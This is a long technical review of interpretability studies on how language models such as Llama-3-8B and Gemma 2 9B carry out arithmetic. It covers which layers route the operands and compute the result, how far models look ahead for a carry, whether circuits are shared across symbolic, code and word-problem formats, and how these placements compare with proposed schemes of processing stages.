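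- Removing components cumulatively, as Mamidanna and colleagues did with attention heads, exposes backups. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since even pairs of Llama-3-8B's 32 MLPs number 496.
- Keeping only a circuit prevents outside components from helping, but the circuit may still contain redundant parts.
- Path patching with later components held at their normal outputs measures a direct effect before those components can compensate. It leaves out any effect that passes through them.
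- Replacing the whole state at the final token also replaces every backup copy there. It can show when the information has arrived, but not which component brought it.

Patching a single head doesn't solve the problem. Replacing the first operand in head 16.21 made the model give the other prompt's answer 98% of the time, but replacing the third operand in head 15.3 did so only 2% of the time, because the backup heads were still supplying the original third operand.

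### What "computed at layer n" can mean

The phrase can stand for several claims, which call for different tests. The table gives the results for the 8B Llama 3 models.

| Claim | Test | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| The final token has enough information to determine the result | Remove all later attention | After layer 16 |
| A linear rule can extract the result | Train a probe | 16 to 19 |
| Later layers use the result instead of the operands | Swap either one between prompts | After MLP 18 |
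| The output matrix can read the result | Apply the logit lens | Around 24, or 23 to 31 for the top token |

Feucht and colleagues ran the swapping test on calendar questions in Llama-3.1-8B. This test comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "computed", because it establishes both that the result is present and that later layers use it. For plain sums, the layer where the result first exists is less clear, because the model partly combines the operands before layer 18.

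Removing a component isn't enough to identify the layer that computes the result. In the invented two-dimensional model, the layer 20 MLP only moves a finished answer into the coordinate that the output matrix reads. Removing this MLP would still make the model unable to choose between 158 and 168, even though the MLP doesn't compute the answer.

The result also need not appear all at once. Wen and colleagues propose that Qwen3-4B estimates a carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and contribute 1.4, while the ones digits add up to 11 and contribute 0.11. The total is 1.51, so the carry is 1. The researchers found that the final-layer states vary smoothly with the unrounded quantity, and they attribute many off-by-one errors to noise in the model's estimate. If the quantity is 1.98, a little noise could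 push the estimate past 2 and change the carry from 1 to 2.

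## Does the same layout hold for word problems, code and numbers split into digits?

Most of the evidence for the layout comes from short prompts such as "226 - 68 =", where each number, including the answer, is a single token. In a word problem, the model must first identify the relevant numbers and operations, which could move the computation to other layers or tokens. Splitting numbers into digits could also move it, because the model then produces 158 over several steps.

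### One calculation in three formats

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* gives three Llama-3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. In every format, the answer is a single token immediately after the prompt. For each operator and format, the researchers used 100 problems that the model got right to find neurons and another 100 to test them.

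They searched the MLPs at the final token, from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B onwards. Patching every neuron separately would take too long, so they first used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from the model's gradients. They then actually patched the 2,000 neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effects and kept the top 200.

The lists for the three formats share the largest fraction of their neurons when each contains the top 50 to 100 per layer. The fraction is smaller in longer lists. The formats therefore seem to share a small core of neurons, not just a large pool that responds to any number.

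To test this core, the researchers set all the other late MLP neurons to their average activations. Keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to the full model's for addition and subtraction. Faithfulness improved more gradually for multiplication and division. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

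When labelled by the method of Nikankin and colleagues, the shared neurons also tend to match the same kinds of rule in each format. The sets of labels that a neuron receives in two formats overlap by 75% on average. But only 31% of the neurons get exactly the same labels in all three formats, and this share ranges from 54% for addition to 20% for multiplication. Requiring an exact match is a strict test because a neuron can have several labels, but the result still suggests that many neurons behave somewhat differently from one format to another.

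### Repairing a failed sum

Llama-3-8B sometimes gets a calculation right in one format and wrong in another. The researchers took up to 600 such cases for each combination of format pair and operator. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the share of failed symbolic problems that the copying corrected.

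| Operation | Repaired from a successful run in code or words |
|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Over 97%, with about 50 neurons per layer |
| Multiplication | 80% to 85% |
| Division | About 90% from word problems, less consistent from code |

Copying the same number of random neurons fixed almost none of the failures. The researchers conclude that most failures happen because the same circuit is in a different state, not because each format has its own circuit.

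The repairs show that the layers and output matrix of the failed run can use activations from another format. They are weaker evidence about why the run failed, because the copied neuron activations come from a run that was about to output the right answer and may already encode that answer. The repair would then work even if the failed run had never retrieved one of the operands. These repairs also go only from code and words to symbols, so they don't show whether a symbolic run could repair a failed word problem.

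Another measurement gives more direct evidence of where the model computes the answer. The researchers trained linear probes to read the answer from the final token's state and recorded the first layer at which a probe was right more than half the time. The results below are for Llama-3-8B.

| Format | Multiplications the model gets right | First layer where the probe passes 50% | Best probe accuracy |
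|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 75.4% | 19 | 92.4% |
| Python | 96.9% | 19 | 96.7% |
| Word problems | 65.3% | 19 | 93.3% |

The layer is also the same for all three formats in each of the smaller models. When a model solves a problem, the operands must therefore reach the final token by about the same depth, whether the problem is written as a sum or a story. The probes can't show which heads move them there.

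### Digits and number words in 13 models

The second cross-format study finds much less sharing. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares "44 + 22 =" with the same sum spelled out in English, Spanish and Italian. It tests 13 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 additions and subtractions of two or three numbers.

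They also used attribution patching, but the two prompts in each pair differed only in their signs, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. Each MLP neuron's score measures how much that neuron shifts the model from its own answer to the second prompt towards its own answer to the first. The search doesn't use correct answers, so it also works in formats where the model is mostly wrong. The "numeric circuit" is the top-scoring 1% of neurons at the last token of the digit prompts.

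| Format | Median accuracy | Top neurons shared with the numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | About 25% | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | About 14% | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | About 13% | 0.47, not significant |

The study reports overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The table converts this to the percentage of each set that is shared. Two random sets would share about 1% of their neurons, so even the Italian overlap is well above chance. But only a quarter of the top neurons for English number words are also among the top neurons for digits.

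The overlap also helps predict which problems a model gets right. When a problem in words barely engages the numeric circuit, the model almost always fails, but strong engagement doesn't guarantee success. De Varda and colleagues checked this with real patching, copying the numeric circuit's activations from the original prompt into the sign-flipped one. The more this restored the original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and significant in 32.

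The circuit measure is a useful predictor, though not always the best one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token explained 20.4% of the variation in correctness for Spanish, while the circuit measure explained only 5.3%. For English, the two were about equal. The correlation is also based on only thirteen models, and those from the same family aren't independent.

Differences in design could explain much of the gap between the two cross-format studies' results. The Llama-3 study kept only problems the model solved, while de Varda and colleagues also kept those it got wrong. Their patching traces only what changes between plus and minus, so it can miss neurons that depend on the operands alone. Each of their prompts also begins with a solved example in the same format, which probably leads the model to answer in words when the problem is in words. Some late neurons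 may therefore differ because "sixty" is a different output token from "66", rather than because the calculation differs.

### Can the late part be shared if the early part isn't?

The reduced model of Mamidanna and colleagues gets almost no word problems or lines of Python right, while the neuron study found a set of neurons that serves all three formats. Both results may hold because the studies interfered with different parts of the model. The reduced model restricts which tokens can exchange information, and when, whereas the neuron study left all the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact. The late MLPs could therefore compute in the same way for every format, while the earlier layers do extra work to find the operands and the operation in a word problem.

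Some evidence suggests that the earlier part differs for word problems. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran patching experiments on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models and concluded that the models first represent a word problem as an abstract expression and then calculate. A bare sum doesn't need that first step. Zhang and colleagues likewise found heads in LLaMA2-7B that matter for school word problems but hardly matter for simple sums.

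Cheng and colleagues also found that when these models answer without written reasoning, the calculation limits their accuracy far more than the abstract formulation does. This fits with the reduced model's failure, because it lacks a step that the full model normally does well.

The data are therefore consistent with the formats sharing the late part of the computation and differing in the early part, but nobody seems to have tested both in one model. The neuron study leaves to future work whether operands are routed the same way across formats. One could run Llama-3-8B on word problems it can solve and remove all attention from layer 17 on, as Yan did for sums. If accuracy stayed high, the model would be finishing its operand fetching by the same layer in word problems as in sums. Finding the heads that matter in each format would then show whether the operands also take the same route.

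### When the answer comes out digit by digit

Llama-3 models process "347 + 231 =" as four number and symbol tokens and output "578" as one. The Gemma and Mistral models split every number into single digits, so they process eight such tokens and output three, with each output digit added to the input for the next.

| The model predicts from | It writes | It has to combine |
|---|---|---|
| "=" | 5 | 3 and 2, and any carry from the tens |
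| "5" | 7 | 4 and 3, and any carry from the ones |
| "7" | 8 | 7 and 1 |

The model thus predicts each output digit from a different final token, and attention has to fetch different operand digits each time. The equals sign no longer has to hold all the information about the result. But the model writes the hundreds digit first, and that digit depends on carries from the right, so the model has to anticipate them before it writes the lower digits.

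Baeumel and colleagues, who described separate groups of neurons for ones, tens and hundreds in Llama-3-8B, ran the same search on Gemma 2 9B. When they patched attention, they found that operand information reached the final token only at layer 28 of 42, a relative depth of 0.67, compared with about 0.5 in Llama-3-8B. In OLMo 2 7B, which has multi-digit number tokens like Llama's, it arrived from layer 17 of 32 for addition. The later arrival in Gemma could come from its single-digit tokens, but they tested only one model of this type, so it could equally be a peculiarity of Gemma.

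The neurons they found in Gemma at the equals sign fit the table above:

- The hundreds group contains 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer and lasts to the end of the model.
- The tens group is large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks sharply.
- The ones group is empty.

None of the sums in this experiment involved a carry, so Gemma could have produced the first digit without using the tens. The temporary tens group suggests that it checks for a carry anyway. Swapping the hundreds group between two prompts changed the first digit almost every time, but the group includes most of the MLP, so this is weak evidence that the group is specialised.

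### How far ahead do they look for a carry?

In another study, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look only one digit ahead. When a model writes the hundreds digit, it adds up the tens digits and ignores the ones. Two of their examples show when this works:

- For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. They produce a carry whatever the ones are, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
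- For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. The carry now depends on whether the ones digits add up to 10 or more. A model that ignores them has to guess between 3 and 4. The answer is 402.

On sets of 100 additions with different carry patterns, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B mostly got the first digit right, except when the tens digits added up to 9. These sums were difficult both when a carry passed through the tens, as in 246 + 155, and when there was no carry, as in 256 + 142.

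Linear probes trained on the state from which the models predict the answer's hundreds digit could read that digit accurately and the tens digit less well. Accuracy for the ones digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Llama-3-8B, which has to output all three digits at once, the probes could read all of them.

The rule also gives a numerical prediction. Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and only a total of 9 leaves the carry open. Counting each total as equally likely, the researchers get:

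(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

Gemma's measured accuracy on the first digit was 97.1% without a solved example and 98.0% with one, and Mistral's was 94.6% and 97.5%. But the 19 totals aren't equally likely. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and one adds up to 18. With random digits, the rule should be right 90% + 5% = 95% of the time. Always guessing "no carry" would raise this only to 95.5%. Gemma does better than that, so it probably uses some information from the ones digits.

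With four operands, the carry into the hundreds can be as high as 3, and more totals of the tens digits leave it undetermined. Baeumel and colleagues' rule predicts 87.8% accuracy on the first digit, or 85% if we weight the totals by how often they occur. They report that measured accuracy falls roughly in line with the rule as the number of operands rises to 11, although with 8 or more the models do somewhat worse than predicted.

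The limit remains when tokens hold several digits. Llama-3-8B writes the sum of two six-digit numbers as two tokens of three digits each, so the first token depends on a carry from the second. The model did well when the hundreds digits alone decided this carry. In 111,382 + 111,634, however, the hundreds digits add up to 9 and the carry comes from the tens. On such sums, the model's accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply.

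The noisy carry estimate that Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen3-4B would cause errors in the same sums, so these errors don't prove that the models have a fixed window of one digit. For 147 + 255, the estimate would be 0.9 from the tens plus 0.12 from the ones, or 1.02. For 256 + 142, it would be 0.98. Both are close to the boundary at 1.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the ones digits vary. The ones digits add up to 10 in 145 + 255 and to 18 in 149 + 259, which gives estimates of 1.00 and 1.08. The two sums should be equally hard under the one-digit rule, but the first should be harder under the noisy estimate. Gemma's better-than-predicted accuracy also fits the noisy estimate, which takes the ones digits into account.

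Carries remain hard to isolate when a model writes out its calculation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) patches in states from a problem with the opposite carry. In 42.2% of cases, the patch favoured the digit that the opposite carry would produce, but it never produced the complete answer that carry implies. The experiment used only 15 pairs of problems, and the paper describes it as exploratory.

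### Small transformers trained only on arithmetic

Researchers can examine a small model more thoroughly than a language model, and they know all its training data. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 701,000 parameters on binary addition and multiplication of numbers from 0 to 127. After training on three-quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs, it also solved almost all the others.

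Interpolating between similar inputs would not be enough for this task. In binary, 1 + 126 is 01111111 and 1 + 127 is 10000000, so changing one input bit can change all eight output bits. Memorising the answers would also be harder than learning to add. The model learned real addition in fewer than 50 passes through the training data. When trained on random outputs instead, it had memorised only 87.8% of the training examples after 1,000 passes.

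Maltoni and Ferrara proposed that the model turns the input tokens into values, calculates with the values, and turns the result back into tokens. They considered this compatible with the findings of Stolfo and colleagues. But it only loosely resembles the later layout, because the three steps don't have to happen in particular parts of the network. The model also writes the lowest bit first, so it never has to compute a carry from digits it hasn't written yet.

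Later patching studies find that small models do some of the calculation before the final token. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), the model computes at each digit of the question whether that digit produces a carry. It then combines these carries at the answer position, even across a long run of digit pairs that sum to nine, as in 555555555 + 444444448. Patching only the carry that determines an answer digit changes only that digit. No single component is necessary, because the model passes the carry along several routes.

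Llama-3-8B can add three numbers without such early work. A model trained only on sums may do this work because an equals sign always follows, so the result is always needed.

A small model trained to multiply handles the carry mostly at the answer position. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) finds that the incoming carry is represented as an angle on a ring after block 3. By block 5 the ring is gone, and the states are arranged by output digit. Patching in the first two blocks, at either the operands or the answer, changes the digit in at most 11% of cases.

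### When patching attention matters more

In this layout, the MLPs (feed-forward blocks) do the calculation. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) tested how far this depends on the MLP's design, using single-layer transformers. The models add 7 to a three-digit number and write the lowest digit first. At each position, they have to add 7, add a carried 1 or copy the digit unchanged.

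The researchers paired inputs that need different operations at the same position. They swapped either the attention output or the feed-forward output and counted how often the predicted digit changed. Swapping the attention output usually changed it more often. At the tens position of the ordinary model, swapping the attention output changed about 50% of predictions, while swapping the feed-forward output changed about 10%. The main exception was the hundreds position, where the feed-forward output had more effect in three of the four designs.

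The feed-forward part nevertheless supplies about 60% of the correct digit's logit at the tens position. Smithline and Mascioli explain that it adds more to the logit in total, while attention carries the information that decides between the competing digits. We would expect the swap to change the answer even if attention only fetched the digits for the feed-forward part, so this doesn't mean that attention does the calculation.

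Removing each component gives stronger evidence that attention can calculate. The researchers compared the ordinary design with a mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward part into several smaller networks and sends each token to one of them. All the intact models in the table get every digit right.

| Feed-forward design | Digits right without the feed-forward part | Digits right without attention |
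|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% | 32.3% |
| Ordinary, a quarter as wide | 23.7% | 19.8% |
| Mixture of four experts | 44.3% | 16.8% |
| Mixture of four experts, tokens assigned by an untrained router | 49.1% | 15.8% |

When fewer feed-forward neurons are available to each token, attention takes over some of the computation. The narrow model shows part of this shift, and splitting the neurons among experts adds to it. Training the router makes no detectable difference.

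The shift also depends on the task. Modular addition needs products that the attention in this model can't easily compute, and the mixture of experts got only 7.5% of answers right without its feed-forward part. The researchers don't claim that the effect carries over to large language models, where later layers could redistribute the work differently.

### Which models remain untested?

Nearly all the open language models in this literature are dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole of each MLP. No study discussed here has traced how a large mixture-of-experts language model routes operands and computes results. If the one-layer results carry over, such a model would do more of the calculation in attention than a dense model does.

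Few studies also cover models that write numbers one digit at a time. Besides the work on Gemma 2 9B, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) patches Gemma-2-2b separately for each combination of operand lengths, and Wen and colleagues probe Qwen3-4B. De Varda and colleagues include larger Qwen models, Mistral, OLMo and Phi-4, but they score only MLP neurons at one position, so their results don't show how the operands reach that position.

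None of these studies covers the leading 2026 systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or that year's largest open-weight models. The closest model studied is Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Anthropic researchers traced a few sums.

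## Do these placements follow a general scheme of stages?

In Llama-3-8B, the MLPs take over from attention about halfway through the model. If layers at a given relative depth did the same kind of work on every task, that would explain the position and let us predict where an untested model brings in its operands. Several research groups have proposed stage schemes of this kind, based mostly on ordinary text and word problems, so short sums can serve as a separate test.

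### Four stages from deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how much a model depends on having each layer in its place. They ran GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters on text from a large mixed corpus. They either deleted a single layer, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next one, or swapped two neighbouring layers.

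Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia but not in GPT-2. When other layers were deleted or swapped, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, and swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one.

The researchers also measured how far back the heads attend, how much attention and MLPs each write, and what the logit lens shows after every layer. They counted "prediction neurons", which strongly raise the probability of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons", which strongly lower it. They propose four stages based on these measurements. The last column of the table applies the stages to "226 - 68 =".

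| Stage | Depth | Evidence | What we would expect in a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Deleting the first layer ruins predictions, and heads attend mostly to nearby tokens | Little to do, since each number is one token |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Attention writes a lot, and the logit lens shows little progress | Attention brings 226 and 68 to "=" |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | MLPs write more, and prediction neurons appear | Many MLP neurons raise 158 |
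| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons | MLPs lower rivals such as 168 |

This is an extrapolation, because the paper's case studies concern words, not numbers. It is also ambiguous. Feature engineering builds information, and prediction ensembling turns existing information into a prediction. The model should work out "the result is 158" in the first half if it counts as a feature, and in the second half if it counts as a prediction. Arithmetic can support the scheme only if the result counts as a prediction.

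Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, so several stages can overlap in one layer. They also note that the stages describe averages over many tokens, and that the model may process particular kinds of token differently, for example in factual recall.

### Three stages from one oversized vector

Another scheme draws different boundaries, based on the start-of-text marker. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the marker's vector suddenly grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers of most models. In the layers after this jump, many heads attend mainly to the marker and copy almost nothing from it, so they are effectively idle.

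The oversized vector also "compresses" the model's representation, in the sense that the vectors at all the positions, taken together, vary almost entirely along one direction. Write M for the squared length of the marker's vector and R for the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The paper proves a bound from which it follows that:

share of the strongest direction ≥ M / (M + R)

If the marker's vector in "226 - 68 =" is 1,000 times as long as each of the other four, the share is at least 1,000,000 / 1,000,004, or 99.9996%.

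This imbalance grows and later declines, and these changes mark the three stages. In the first 20% of the layers, tokens exchange information broadly. From 20% to 85% of the depth, the representation is compressed and most mixing stops. In the last 15%, the other vectors catch up in length, and heads attend to specific positions, such as the previous token.

Read literally, the scheme predicts that the operands reach "=" in the first fifth of the model. In Llama-3-8B, they arrive 0.47 to 0.50 of the way through the model, in the middle of the stage in which mixing has supposedly stopped. But the measurements used to show that mixing stops could easily miss this transfer. Suppose that in a five-token prompt, a head attends only to the marker from the first four tokens and only to "226" from "=". Its average attention to the marker is 0.8. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count any head above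 0.3 as idle, so they would count this one as idle even though it delivers an operand.

Their mixing score has the same limitation. It is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens and zero when the head attends to only one. A head that attends only to 226 would therefore score zero, like an idle head.

"Compression" is also compatible with fetching two numbers, because it describes the whole set of vectors, which the marker dominates. It doesn't imply that the vector at "=" holds less information. The researchers also found that some heads are idle on most prompts but active on others, as we would expect of heads that fetch operands.

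The early boundary is hard to apply to Llama-3-8B because the marker's vector is very large in almost all of the model's layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call the model an extreme outlier. When they removed the first MLP's contribution to the marker, both the idle heads and the compression disappeared. This supports their explanation of those two effects, but it does not explain why the operands arrive around layer 16.

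### One boundary in the middle

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) describe a change halfway through the model, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school word problems. Around the middle of its 80 layers, the amount each layer adds drops sharply relative to what is already in the residual stream, with the largest drop for attention. The additions tend to point away from the existing state in most of the first half, then tend to reinforce it in the second half.

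The researchers also skipped layers at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half made almost no difference, except for a few layers at the very top. So the first half of the layers prepares most of the information that later tokens use from earlier ones.

For a sum, this predicts that the operand tokens should stop mattering about halfway through. Csordás and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.1 8B on a simple arithmetic question. For each token at each layer, they replaced the state with an average state, which erases the token's contribution. All the tokens mattered until the middle of the model and hardly mattered afterwards. Yan, and Mamidanna and colleagues, found nearly the same boundary in Llama-3-8B using other methods.

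Csordás and colleagues also conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction, using information that is already there. This fits arithmetic less well. In Llama-3-8B, the operands are there after layer 16, but the model still has to combine them. The output of MLP 20 also points slightly away from the incoming state instead of reinforcing it. We could call this "refining" only if the word includes working out an answer for the first time.

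### The depths side by side

Comparing models by relative depth assumes that a deeper model spreads the same work over more layers. Csordás and colleagues found support for this in two Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. They trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one, and the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. If the large model had used its additional layers for new kinds of work, some of its layers should have had no good match in the small model.

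The table collects the placements for arithmetic, along with the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small.

| Model | Layers | Attention brings in the numbers | Late MLPs begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 12 | 0.42 to 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.28 to 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 0.39 to 0.64, or 0.32 to 0.57 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 0.38 to 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.50 |
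| Llama-3-70B | 80 | – | 0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | Around 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | Around 0.67 | 0.67 |

For GPT-J, the first attention range comes from Stolfo and colleagues and the second from Mamidanna and colleagues. If Stolfo and colleagues number layers from 1 in their plots, the first range is about 0.04 lower. In their study, the MLPs with the largest effect are at 0.68 to 0.71, somewhat after the start given in the table.

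Differences of a few hundredths in the last column mean little because the column combines different measurements. For Pythia, GPT-J and both Llama-3 models, it gives the first layer where a linear probe can decode the answer. For GPT-2 small, it gives the first MLP at the last token in the circuit. For LLaMA2-7B, it gives the layer where the MLPs' output begins to resemble the answer. For OLMo and Gemma, it gives the layer by which the operands have arrived.

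All eight values lie between 0.44 and 0.67. This clustering is loose but probably real. If each value were equally likely to fall anywhere in the model, all eight would be this close together only about once in 5,000 tries. The chance rises to about one in 160 if we allow only the middle 60% of the layers, since the first layers have to process the numbers and the last ones have to prepare the output. It is higher still in practice, because three of the models are Llamas and others have similar designs.

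### What speaks for a match

Five of the eight models switch to the late MLPs within 0.06 of the halfway point. Lad and colleagues place the change from attention to MLPs at the halfway point, and Csordás and colleagues find that attention's contribution drops there.

The two Llama-3 models provide the best evidence. If addition needed about 16 layers of preparation regardless of model size, Llama-3-70B should switch at layer 16, as the smaller model does. That would be a relative depth of 0.20, but it switches at layer 39. Something therefore scales with the model's depth, and it isn't obvious why addition should need 39 layers of preparation in one model and 16 in the other. Csordás and colleagues found the general change around the same depth in Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same number of layers as Llama-3-70B.

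The bag of heuristics in the late MLPs also resembles prediction ensembling, since no single neuron determines the answer. Similarly, Lad and colleagues found that a probe using several prediction neurons predicted more accurately whether the suffix "-ing" came next than a probe using any one of them.

### What speaks against it

Five of the seven heads in GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit are in layer 6 or later, in the half of the model where the MLPs should dominate. GPT-2 small should be one of the best fits, because Lad and colleagues derived their stages partly from it. Fuzzy boundaries between stages can accommodate these late heads, but a scheme that allows so much overlap doesn't predict very much. Pythia-6.9B, which Lad and colleagues also studied, fits better.

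Gemma 2 9B also fits the scheme poorly, because its operands arrive about two-thirds of the way through its layers. This might be because it splits numbers into single-digit tokens, but a scheme that applies to every task shouldn't need an exception for that.

The robustness result applies even less well to arithmetic. A model can usually do without any one middle layer on ordinary text, but when Llama-3-8B computes a sum, blocking the final token's reading in layer 15 alone causes a large drop in performance. Csordás and colleagues note that earlier studies of skipping and reordering layers consistently found mathematical tasks to be the exception.

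The stages come from curves averaged over ordinary text, which contains very few sums. A model could process sums in an unusual place without visibly changing those curves, which weakens the link between the general schemes and arithmetic.

### Why the order proves little

Transformers doing arithmetic use attention first and then MLPs. This order matches the four-stage scheme, but it can't support any stage scheme, because a model with no general stages would show the same order. MLPs can't read other positions, so any transformer that subtracts at the final token needs attention to bring in the operands first.

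The architecture would also allow the model to subtract at "68", so the evidence that Llama-3-8B does not do this is informative.

The forced order also doesn't determine the layers where these steps happen. Attention could bring in both operands in layer 2, and the MLPs could finish by layer 8. The first MLP of Llama-3-8B already adds basic facts about each number, and the forced order doesn't explain why the numbers that the answer depends on don't reach the final token until layers 15 and 16.

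A general scheme of stages could explain these placements, because the heads that gather information for a prediction might mostly develop near the middle layers. But the cause could also be specific to arithmetic. The model may use the same late MLPs for bare sums and word problems, and in a word problem it must first work out which numbers to use. Training might therefore place the shared computation late enough for word problems, even though a bare sum could start earlier. Either explanation fits the finding that the answer becomes readable at layer 19 in symbols, code and word problems.

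### The same two steps inside a word

The forced order should appear wherever a model combines information from two tokens, not only when it answers questions. A study of how models put words together finds it in the network's early layers.

A tokenizer sometimes splits a word into pieces, which the model must combine before it can use the word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that normally have a single token, so they could compare the result with the state the model produces for the intact word. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B.

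The model recovers some split words, such as "poor" from "po" and "or", but doesn't properly recover others, such as "error" from "err" and "or". Because the last piece is the same, any difference between the two must come from the first piece, which only attention can carry to the last position. Patching the attention output of layer 1 from "poor" into "error" moved the final state 53% of the way towards "poor".

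The opposite comparison used "folder" and "food", which share the first piece, "fo". Attention therefore carries almost the same information for both words, and patching its output closed only 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. So attention moves information from the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

The work is divided as it is in arithmetic, but at a relative depth of 0.03 instead of 0.50. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models. The steps took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which helps attention heads find tokens by their distance, and 5 to 10 layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

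GPT-2 small belongs to the slower group, which might help explain why its greater-than heads are spread so widely. But GPT-J and Pythia take seven or eight layers to bring in their operands, and position encoding can't explain why they differ from Llama-3-8B, because all three use rotary encoding.

This is consistent with the scheme of Lad and colleagues, whose first stage covers this kind of word-building. But we can't recognise their later stages by the order of attention and MLPs, because a model can go through both steps in a single early layer and again around its middle.

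### Facts are ready much earlier

Factual recall relies on MLPs at different token positions than arithmetic does. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", early MLPs retrieve information about Merkel at her name, and attention later moves the needed information to the last token. Stolfo and colleagues found that in GPT-J, the last-token MLPs, which are important for sums, contribute little to factual recall.

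Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how early the model can answer from the state at the name without updating that state further. They copied the state after a given layer into all later layers and checked whether the model still gave the answer, such as "German". Over 2,000 facts per model, the earliest layer that worked averaged 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B (a relative depth of about 0.14) and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B (about 0.22).

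They then looked for layers that the state at the name could skip. They replaced the states at the skipped layers with states from a prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates, so that nothing there could help with the right answer. A set of layers with at least one gap was needed for 33.1% of the facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 78.6% in Qwen3 8B. The set of layers can also differ between facts.

In about four-fifths of cases, another set of layers also produced the answer. These alternative sets ended much later, on average around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Some combinations of early layers from one set and later layers from another also produced the answer.

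This fits poorly with the idea that each depth has its own kind of work. If the model can retrieve the same fact by layer 5 or by layer 14, the depth of retrieval isn't fixed even for one prompt. But Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses the later routes without intervention. The layer where these routes end also depends on the method. Filling the skipped layers with the name's own earlier state moved the average end point in Llama from layer 14 to about 18.

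For arithmetic, comparing the main routes is more useful. In Llama 3.1 8B, information about a person is ready at a relative depth of about 0.14, while the closely related Llama-3-8B starts combining operands at the final token at about 0.50. MLPs therefore don't always compute in the second half of the network, but the narrower claim that the MLPs at the last token turn gathered information into an answer in the second half still holds.

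### Do harder problems use more layers?

If the stages have fixed depths, a longer problem should have to fit into the same layers as a short one. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by how much each layer matters:

depth score = sum of (layer × importance) / sum of importance

For example, suppose layers 10, 20 and 30 have importances of 3, 2 and 1. The score is (30 + 40 + 30) / 6, or 16.7. If a harder problem reversed the importances, the score would rise to 23.3.

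The researchers used maths problems of varying difficulty and questions requiring different numbers of factual steps, with 20 examples per level. The score didn't rise with difficulty in either set. In their arithmetic example, numbers used later in the calculation didn't stay important into later layers than earlier numbers did. They conclude that the models don't solve one part of a problem and then pass its result to deeper layers for the next part.

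The results for Llama-3-8B partly agree. The model can read all three operands of A + B + C in the same two layers, even though the sum takes two additions. But multiplication involves heads in a much wider range of layers than addition, so the operation can affect the layout even if the number of steps doesn't. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the logit lens shows the results of larger sums in later layers, though this may only mean they become readable later.

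Csordás and colleagues found a different pattern in small models (244 million parameters) trained from scratch only on mathematics. In the four problems they examined, these models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. A pretrained Llama fine-tuned on such problems mostly kept using the same depth regardless of the step.

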